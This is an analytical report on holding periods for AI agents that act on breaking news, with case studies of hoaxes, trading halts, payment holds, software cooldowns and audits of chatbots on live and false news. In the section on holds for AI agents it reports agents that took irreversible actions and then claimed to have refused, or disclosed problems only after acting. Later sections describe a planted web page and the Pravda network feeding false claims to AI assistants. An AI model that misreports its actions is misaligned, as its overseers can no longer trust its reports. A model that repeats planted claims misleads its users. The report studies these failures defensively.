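A correction from someone without authority may have little effect. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, gas tanks exploded near Urayasu, and Twitter users warned of chemically contaminated rain. According to *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, the first correction appeared 90 minutes after the first warning, but the rumor kept spreading faster than the corrections. About 21 hours after the rumor began, the city hall announced that the fire department had found no scientific basis for it,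 and it soon died out. An agent that accepted any correction could have rejected the rumor after 90 minutes, while one that required an official source would have waited almost a day.

Some claims have no obvious person to deny them. In the 2022 election data, fact-checkers addressed all nine rumors about statistically improbable results, but only six of 32 about people being unable to vote. Wack and colleagues attribute the gap to fact-checkers' preference for claims that are easy to disprove over first-person accounts. Election officials can publish vote totals, but they can't quickly show that a particular voter wasn't turned away.

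Zubiaga and colleagues also point out that disproving a claim is generally harder than proving one. A single clear photograph may establish that something happened, but showing that it didn't may require ruling out many possibilities. An official denial may also carry little weight, as with the Twitter rumor that Vladimir Putin faced a palace coup.

A builder could therefore have the agent identify who can refute a story before setting the delay. For a reported bank failure, this is the bank's regulator or the deposit insurer. For an accusation of secret fraud, there may be nobody who can refute it, in which case a longer wait would add little.

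### Stories timed for silence

A forger can choose an hour when the person who could deny the story is unavailable. On August 25, 2000, a press-release wire issued a fake release announcing that the chief executive of Emulex, a California technology company, had resigned and that regulators were investigating its accounts. The release went out at 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, or 6:30 a.m. at Emulex. Executives began to arrive about half an hour later, and no one had called the company to verify the story, according to a case study from Page (2023), an association for corporate communications executives.

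The stock fell by almost $61 in the 16 minutes after a news service repeated the story at 10:13, according to the SEC (2000). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. If an agent had read the release at 9:30 and waited 30 minutes, it could have sold at 10:00, just as the first executives reached their desks. The SEC did not allege that the forger timed the release to come out before executives were at work, but another forger could do so.

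Election law can also keep denials out of the news. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which a leading candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. Both people on the recording quickly denied it, but *Beyond the deepfake hype* explains that the country was in a pre-election period when the media may not discuss election news. An agent that searched only news sites could easily have missed the denials.

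Suppose a false story appears at night and nobody can deny it for eight hours. An agent that uses the 81-minute delay acts before any denial is possible. Its payoff is −0.29*V*, which is worse than acting at once, because the wait has reduced the gain from true stories without exposing any false ones. The best delay in this case is about ten hours, and its payoff is only 0.14*V*. A fixed delay is therefore easy to exploit. A safer rule would start the delay only when someone who can deny the story is available, and alert a person if the matter can't wait until morning.

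### Checking during the wait

An agent that only waits depends on somebody else to expose a false story. If it also calls or emails the person who would know, it may find out much sooner. Suppose this reduces the half-life of false stories in the original example from 20 minutes to five. The best delay then falls from 81 minutes to 29, and the payoff rises from 0.65*V* to 0.81*V*, because the agent avoids more false stories and acts sooner on true ones.

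Automated searches are even faster, but they can find only what someone has already published. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser tool that searches for evidence about a claim and gives a verdict in 8 to 17 seconds. At that speed, an agent can repeat the search every minute while the treasurer tries to reach the bank.

If every company's agent waits for others to investigate, false stories will take longer to come to light, so the same holding period will protect each company less.

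## Deployed systems: rules that delay consequential actions

Stock exchanges, British banks, blockchain lenders and software tools all delay some actions so that somebody has time to check them. None of these delays were designed for AI agents that read the news, but the treasurer could borrow from each. Good evidence of how well they work exists mainly for software, because the registries that distribute it can record when a malicious release appeared and when they removed it.

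### Trading halts

Nasdaq may halt trading in a stock when it asks the company for information about material news, meaning news likely to matter to investors. The company is the source most likely to have this information. Whenever trading in its shares is unusual, the company must also find out whether it has news to disclose, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024).

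A halt also removes the main disadvantage of waiting. A trader who waits half an hour alone may lose the gain to faster traders, but during a halt the faster traders have to wait too.

It is difficult to halt trading early enough. In the Emulex hoax, Nasdaq stopped trading only after the shares had plunged. Automatic pauses can start sooner because they don't depend on anyone's judgment, but they don't involve checking the news. Avon's stock paused automatically during the fake takeover bid, yet heavy trading continued between the pauses.

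An exchange can also schedule a trading halt for a time when errors are likely. A 2026 filing published by the SEC describes Nasdaq's argument for a halt after a reverse stock split, in which a company merges several shares into one, raising the price per share. Nasdaq wanted to open such a stock at 9:00 a.m. instead of 4:00 a.m. so that the exchange and traders could catch faulty orders before trading began.

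It is hard to measure how much harm halts prevent, because nobody can observe the prices at which a halted stock would have traded.

### Suspicious payments

Since October 30, 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone tricked the customer into making it. Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receipt. In *Payments*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Treasury minister Blake (2026) describes this as an additional 72 hours. Weekends don't count, so a bank could hold a payment ordered on a Thursday until the following Wednesday.

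The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied, even if the four days aren't over. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it. The bank pays any interest or late fees the delay causes, but it doesn't compensate the customer for a missed investment opportunity.

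An unusual payment alone isn't enough to justify a delay, and the FCA treats it only as a reason to look further. In its *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments*, the trade body UK Finance expected banks to intervene mainly for the most vulnerable customers and for life-changing sums, and to let other payments through as usual.

The FCA wants banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether it went ahead. No one appears to have published figures on how much fraud the delays have stopped or how many legitimate payments they have held up.

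The rule would probably not protect a British company whose AI agent moved its cash in response to a false news story, because a transfer to the company's own account at another bank rarely looks like fraud. All but the smallest businesses can also agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them.

### Delayed prices and challenge periods

MakerDAO, a lending system that runs on a blockchain, issues a digital currency against cryptocurrency that borrowers put up as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the system sells it, so a false price could trigger sales that are very hard to reverse. According to MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)*, a new price takes effect only after a delay. MakerDAO set the delay at one hour when it began accepting several kinds of collateral, to give holders of its voting tokens time to notice a bug or an attack. Reflexer's *Oracle Security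 Module* describes a similar delay in another system, along with a switch that stops price updates. Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)* shows that MakerDAO's successor has kept the module.

Unlike the British rule, this delay applies to every price, so it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem first. But true prices also arrive late, so in a crash the system may treat a bad loan as safe for another hour. MakerDAO's earlier system didn't delay the price of ether, its only collateral, because it also used that price to sell the collateral. Similarly, a cash agent can wait before deciding to sell an investment, but it needs a current price when it sells.

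UMA, a service that reports real-world outcomes to blockchain programs, uses a challenge period instead. The betting site Polymarket uses UMA to settle bets. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, a deposit they can lose. If nobody objects, the outcome becomes final after about two hours. A challenger has to put up the same amount, typically $750, and the challenge starts a new round with a new proposal. A second challenge leads to 24 to 48 hours of debate, followed by a vote among UMA token holders that takes about 48 hours.

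A bet on the war in Ukraine exposed a weakness in this process. Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025, according to Ukranews' *ISW analyst changed the battle map which affected bets on Myrnohrad*. The rules, given in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, depended on a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. Russia would count as having captured a certain intersection if any part of it was red on the map, and losing it later would not change the result.

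Someone then edited the map to show an advance that had not happened. Responsible Statecraft reported that Polymarket paid the winners and that the edit was gone by the next morning. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorized and apologized. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the false advance before 10:48 UTC on November 15, but ISW says the edit was made the following night.

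A challenge period gives people a chance to show that a proposed answer is wrong. Here the answer was right under the rules because the map was red, so even a challenger with proof that no Russian soldier had reached the intersection would have had a weak case. ISW removed the edit before its normal work began on November 16, so a longer wait could have exposed it, but that would have helped only if the rules let a correction count. An instruction to move the cash "if an approved site reports that the bank has failed" has the same flaw, because the agent needs to check whether the bank has failed, not whether the site still carries the report.

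Allowing only approved people to propose outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because an approved proposer could have read the same red map. UMA's token holders voted for such a restriction in August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer design that keeps the challenge window and the vote on disputed outcomes.

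### How quickly people find malicious software

Most software includes packages, which are components that other people write and publish in public registries such as npm and PyPI. Many companies use tools that install new versions automatically. An attacker who steals a package author's credentials can publish a malicious version in that author's name, much as a hacker can put a false story on an approved news site.

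A cooldown is a minimum age that a software release must reach before a tool will use it. During the wait, security companies or the registry's staff may find any malicious code, and the registry can remove it. In July 2026, GitHub made a cooldown the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot waits at least three days before proposing a release, except for security fixes, which it proposes immediately.

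Registries often remove malicious versions of popular packages within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for about two hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives timings for two packages. The first report about LiteLLM arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block the release. For Telnyx, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes and the block another 1 hour 57 minutes. The malicious LiteLLM versions still received more than 119,000 downloads.

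William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post, examined ten attacks. Eight had a window of less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of the ten.

These figures measure how long malicious releases stayed available, not how many attacks cooldowns have stopped, and they cover only discovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that lies dormant for months. A news hold similarly does little against a false story that nobody can quickly refute.

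Adoption was still low before the default changed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set a Dependabot cooldown by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice, and no project had abandoned cooldowns entirely. Another project had misspelled the setting, so its cooldown had no effect. An agent's owner could make the same mistake and should test the hold with a harmless transaction.

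### If everyone waits

If people discover malicious software only when it harms someone, a universal three-day cooldown just delays the harm by three days. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts the argument that followed Woodruff's proposal. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) adds the moral objection that people who wait rely on others getting hacked first.

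Woodruff replied that malware can be discovered without anyone falling victim to it. Security companies scan new releases because finding malware is good for business, and registries and package authors also want to catch it early. He also thinks universal adoption is unrealistic, since some people will always want the newest version.

The March 2026 attack on Axios, another npm package, partly supports him. Scanners may not wait, but someone has to act on their warnings. An automated scanner flagged a malicious component within six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, but the infected versions of Axios were online for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

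The LiteLLM case is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* says the industry discovered the attack because a bug in the malware crashed victims' computers. Woodruff, in carlana's forum thread about Paterson's essay, says that scanning organizations found it and that nobody needed to become a victim. PyPI received 13 reports from what it calls concerned users, which fits either account. If Trend Micro is right, a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer, and even longer if everyone had been waiting.

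Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. Scanners and volunteers could examine it then, and the package's authors would get a notice that might alert them to a release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks instant publication would be hard to take away now that developers expect it.

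For many news stories, the person best placed to expose a hoax has no reason to wait for others to act on it. A bank, for example, wants to deny a false report of its failure whether or not any depositor has moved money. But when nobody is watching for a story, a sudden price move may be what alerts the company. If every trading agent waited, the price might not move and the company might notice the story later, but a forger would also have less to gain from spreading it.

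News organizations can't hold breaking news for three days, but a company that supplies many cash agents could check a story once for all its customers. The deposit insurer would then receive one call instead of two hundred, and no customer would have to be the first to move its money.

### Holds for AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested a holding period on an agent that reads the news. Several recent experiments on other tasks suggest that the hold should be in the software around the model, where the model can't skip it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a model sometimes cancelled a record even though another record also matched the request. In one version of the test, the model mentioned the other match in 63 percent of the runs in which it cancelled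 a record, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested two controls on agents that sometimes undid correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. One was a written rule that required new, checkable evidence before any reversal or deletion. The other was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked such steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The written rule reduced the severity of false confessions by about 57 percent and the gate by about 42 percent, so neither was sufficient. A news agent's gate would also need a stricter standard of evidence, because an agent misled by a false article could otherwise cite that article to pass the gate.

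**Reversibility.** The length of a hold should depend on how hard the action is to undo, since *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists irreversibility among the main reasons why agents' errors are hard to manage. The treasurer might use rules like these, with times and sums chosen only for illustration:

| Action | Cost of undoing it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the treasurer | Almost none | Act at once |
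| Prepare a transfer without sending it | Almost none | Act at once and tell the treasurer |
| Move Friday's payroll money | Small | Wait 15 minutes while checking with the deposit insurer |
| Move all the cash | Large | Wait for the treasurer's approval |
| Warn other companies about the bank | Impossible to undo fully | Never without approval |

Instead of selling all the shares, a trader can hedge by buying an option that pays off if the share price falls, just as the treasurer can move only the payroll money. The trader can lose no more on the option than they paid for it, though its price may already have jumped.

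Easily reversible steps still need a record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, agents acted more readily when they could undo a step, and told the user little about it. For example, if an agent prepares a transfer without telling anyone, another employee could later send it by mistake.

The British payment rule is a good model for checking during a delay, because the bank must use the delay to contact someone and must end it once it has an answer. An agent should likewise record what would settle the matter and whom it has asked. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on, sending relevant news to that decision until the deadline for changing it, and checking the decision again when it takes effect. In controlled tests, fresh information at the time of the decision was not enough, because the facts could change before the action.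 However, the system treats incoming news as trustworthy, and misleading updates led models with weak judgment to abandon correct decisions.

**Cancellation.** A denial that the agent can authenticate, such as one from the deposit insurer's known phone number, should cancel the transfer. An unverified denial should only extend the hold, since a forger could have written it. But a forger could then keep a company's money in a failing bank by publishing one denial after another, so the hold needs a maximum length, after which a person should decide. In UMA's process, by contrast, a proposal becomes final if no one objects in time, which is dangerous if the people who could object are asleep.

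**Urgency.** Dependabot reasonably lets security fixes skip its cooldown, but a reader commenting on Brockmeier's article warned that a malicious package author could abuse any such exception. False news usually looks urgent too, so an agent should not shorten a hold just because a story seems to require immediate action. Confirmation from the deposit insurer would be a much better reason to shorten it.

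**Human approval.** The limit above which a person must approve transfers should apply to the day's total, or an agent could avoid it by splitting a large transfer into small ones. Approvals can also become a formality, and the treasurer will review a few large transfers more carefully than fifty small ones. Dependabot, for example, proposes updates for a person to review, but Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which other automated tools accepted 8.17 percent of its proposals.

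Some products for agents already include human review. Paterson's side project Soapstones is a shared collection of instructions that AI agents write for one another. Before an instruction becomes public, Paterson wants moderators to check it for attacks and the agent's owner to approve sharing it.

**Staggered release.** If two hundred companies' agents read a false story at 9:10 and each waits exactly an hour, they will all move their money at 10:10, so the hold only delays the bank run. If each agent adds a random wait of up to an hour after the fixed one, about three companies will move their money each minute from 10:10. If the bank then publishes a convincing denial at 10:30, about 67 companies will already have acted, but the other 133 can cancel.

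A company acting alone has little reason to accept the extra wait, because if the story is true, the companies that withdraw first are the safest. A trading halt avoids this problem by stopping everyone, but a bank can't copy it, since refusing withdrawals would look like proof that it had failed. A supplier whose agents manage cash for many companies could impose the random wait on all of them, though customers who expect to be faster than the rest might switch to a supplier without one.

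## Audits: how AI assistants handle live news, true and false

A holding period gives an agent time to check a story, which helps only if the agent can find the news and judge it. Journalists and researchers have tested commercial AI assistants by asking them about current events. The scores are easy to misread because most of these audits cover only real events or only false claims. A chatbot could get a perfect score for resisting false claims by denying everything, or do well on real news by believing everything.

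### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, why the United States had captured him. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen," according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes Wired's story. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that claims of it probably came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. They must have searched the web, since the event was only a few hours old.

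Wired called the denials expected behavior because the version of ChatGPT it used had training data only up to September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). On January 5, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in two days, so the center concluded that ChatGPT searches inconsistently. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use automatic routing to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

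ChatGPT was therefore right within two days, and possibly much sooner. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok by January 5 and found most of them accurate.

None of the four defenses would have prevented the denials, because they apply only to reports an agent has already found. A builder could require the agent to search before it dismisses any story, as Anthropic tells Claude to do with recent news.

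Fake pictures of Maduro's capture made the real event harder to verify. People on social media shared photographs that supposedly showed guards leading him across an airfield. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a watermark detector traced some of them to Google's AI tools. An agent that checked the pictures should have rejected them without concluding that the capture was false too.

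### Searching or reading

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) measured how often assistants miss recent events by testing 13 models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. A language model wrote the questions from articles by about 100 reputable outlets, and a person checked them. Each question had a short factual answer and was meant to require more than one article. Another model graded the answers.

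The researchers gave every model the same search tool and let each model open up to five pages per question. They also tested two developers' own search services, without controlling how much those could search. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | No search | One search | Up to five searches | Developer's own search service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 62.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
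| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 53.5% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 48.5% | 84.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 29.5% | 60.5% | Not tested |

Some of the correct answers given without a search were good guesses. For example, several models inferred from the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad that it had attacked a Venezuelan dock.

The software around a model can matter more than the model. GPT-5.2 gained 16 points with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 42 points with Anthropic's. The researchers could only guess why, because the companies disclose little about how the services work. More searching usually helped, but Claude's accuracy fell from 82 to 67 percent when the limit rose from five searches to seven. The models also opened few full pages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question but only 0.6 page visits, so it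 often relied on the short extracts in the search results. An extract may omit the sentence that names an article's source, which an agent needs to trace the evidence root.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a study by Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, examined more closely why assistants fail. From February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers asked six models with web search 150 multiple-choice questions a day, based on that day's BBC News reports in six languages. Four models scored above 90 percent, GPT-5 scored 85 percent and GPT-4o mini scored 69 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 95.6 percent, but it had also written the questions. When the models had no answers to choose from, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points.

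Searching caused more errors than reading did. In 38.8 percent of the errors, the model failed to retrieve a useful source. In another 32.7 percent, it found a relevant article whose details differed from the BBC report. Those articles were not necessarily wrong, since early reports of a disaster often give different death tolls. An agent that required two sources to agree on every detail would therefore reject many true stories. It should compare the central claim, such as whether a bank has failed, and allow smaller details to differ.

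The researchers also changed one fact in each question, such as who had done something, and added the option "insufficient information to answer." Grok 4 got 70 percent of these questions right, while GPT-5 got 19 percent, barely better than guessing among six options. GPT-5's 85 percent on the original questions would therefore poorly predict how it handles a false report. The altered questions are a milder test than a fabricated event, because most of their content was true.

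Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar pattern in fact-checking, where extra reasoning barely helped models and web search helped unevenly. Evidence that the researchers had selected helped more, which suggests that even an agent nobody is attacking could benefit from a good source list.

### How often assistants repeat false claims

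NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests the leading chatbots. In January 2026, it tested 11 of them on ten false claims about topics in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). It tested 11 chatbots again in May, but readers have to request the report to see the results.

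NewsGuard tests each claim with three prompts: a neutral one, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and one that imitates a person trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Critics object that the last two invite false answers. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users do have an agenda. This is a fair defense of the test as a measure of misuse, but the treasurer's agent isn't trying to produce propaganda, so the neutral and leading prompts are more relevant to it.

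The scores are also unstable because each round has only ten claims. Chatbots failed 40 percent of the time in June 2025 and 25 percent in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). They are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. A fifth of the July failures were answers in which the chatbot neither repeated the claim nor debunked it. Counting these as failures is reasonable for readers who want to know whether a story is true, but an agent that declines to act on a false report has made no mistake.

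Chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard links the rise to live web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to refuse. Adding search can therefore make chatbots less likely to reject true news, as in the Maduro case, but more likely to accept false news.

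A newer test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard had clearer scoring rules. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. If it did only some of these, NPR called it muddled and counted it as a failure.

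The summaries some search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search results, counting a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the summaries did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

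Two of the answers show how differently chatbots treat sources. Asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, in effect looking for the evidence root. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point never published the story, which came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

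These stories had been circulating long enough for NewsGuard to publish fact-checks, which the chatbots could have found. But a published fact-check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) questioned several models before and after it published articles about false claims, and some models gave misinformation both times.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions instead of known falsehoods. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and a BBC/EBU guide to the findings. They found that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader. Not all of these answers were false. *Nearly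 half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* lists serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of all answers and major errors of fact in 20 percent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The journalists assessed these answers in June and July 2025, so the rates may no longer hold, although the EBU was still citing them a year later (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). More recent research described by NPR still found sourcing problems, with about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries unsupported by the cited sources. An agent that counts citations as corroboration would need to open each cited page and check that it supports the claim.

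### A planted web page

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether a single page could change what AI assistants tell people. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim as fact, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude did not repeat it as fact, and some of the other chatbots' answers included a note that it might be a joke, according to Futurism.

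A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several blog posts and a BBC article had by then repeated the original claim, though the BBC article said it was false. An agent that checks a report of a bank failure by counting the pages that mention it could similarly treat the bank's own denial as further support.

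The companies told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported that Google had updated its spam policies to say they also apply to AI-generated answers. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Google describes the update as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The policies give Google grounds to remove a deceptive page, but the page can still do damage before anyone notices it.

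Germain chose a subject with almost no competing pages, which made the test hard for a chatbot. A false report of breaking news also has few competing pages.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish no original reporting. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, which spread 207 false claims. Some researchers suspect that the network is really aimed at AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming."

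In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of answers, according to The Decoder. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

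Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets have barely covered, so that a search finds mostly poor sources. Their evidence is the pattern across different kinds of questions. Each question produced 32 answers, so the citation rates are easy to calculate:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
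| 5 adapted from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| 5 about obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Citations appeared in an eighth of the answers about obscure claims and in none of those about widely debunked claims, so the overall rate of 8 percent depends on the mix of questions. NewsGuard tested only stories that the network had spread, so its higher rate is not surprising.

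The choice of topics is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5 and 33 percent. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of using prompts designed to evade safety filters, and of counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The two tests also covered different sets of chatbots. A November article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported an informal repeat of two NewsGuard questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot correctly dismissed both claims.

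The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes how stories that spread across fringe sites eventually reach AI systems through such gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially. Their results are reassuring for a person who asks about well-known claims, but much less so for an agent that follows breaking news, because every fabricated event starts in a data void.

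### When a second source helps

A rule requiring two evidence roots would have kept an agent from acting on Germain's claim, because the blog posts and the BBC article all led back to one page. Under the same rule, the missing confirmation that Meta AI noted in a late caveat would have been a reason not to act. Against the Pravda network, the rule works only if the agent recognizes that many sites are republishing the same material. A detector that compares wording would probably miss translated copies, so the agent might also need a list of known network sites.

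The rule would not have changed ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. By 9 a.m. there was enough evidence to satisfy the rule, but ChatGPT didn't search for it. In the first minutes after Trump's announcement, however, the rule would have made an agent wait for someone else to confirm the capture, as officials in both countries later did.

The rule does the most harm when only one outlet has a true story. Suppose a local newspaper learns at 9:00 that the treasurer's bank has failed, and no other reporter confirms it until 9:20. For those 20 minutes, the rule blocks the true story just as it would block a hoax. The passage filters and counting rules that researchers tested have the same weakness.

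The audits provide little evidence about those first 20 minutes. LiveNewsBench drew on articles published up to 11 days after an event, and some of the false stories NPR used were months old. Assistants probably do worse when a story is new. NPR cites a working paper by Wack, a political persuasion researcher, that found AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common.

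The audits also measure answers, not actions. NPR can score an answer as muddled, but the cash agent either moves the money or doesn't, and if its threshold is low, a muddled answer could trigger the transfer. A wrong denial can also cause harm. A person who read ChatGPT's answer on January 3 could have checked the television news, but an unsupervised agent with a payment due in Caracas might have sent the money.
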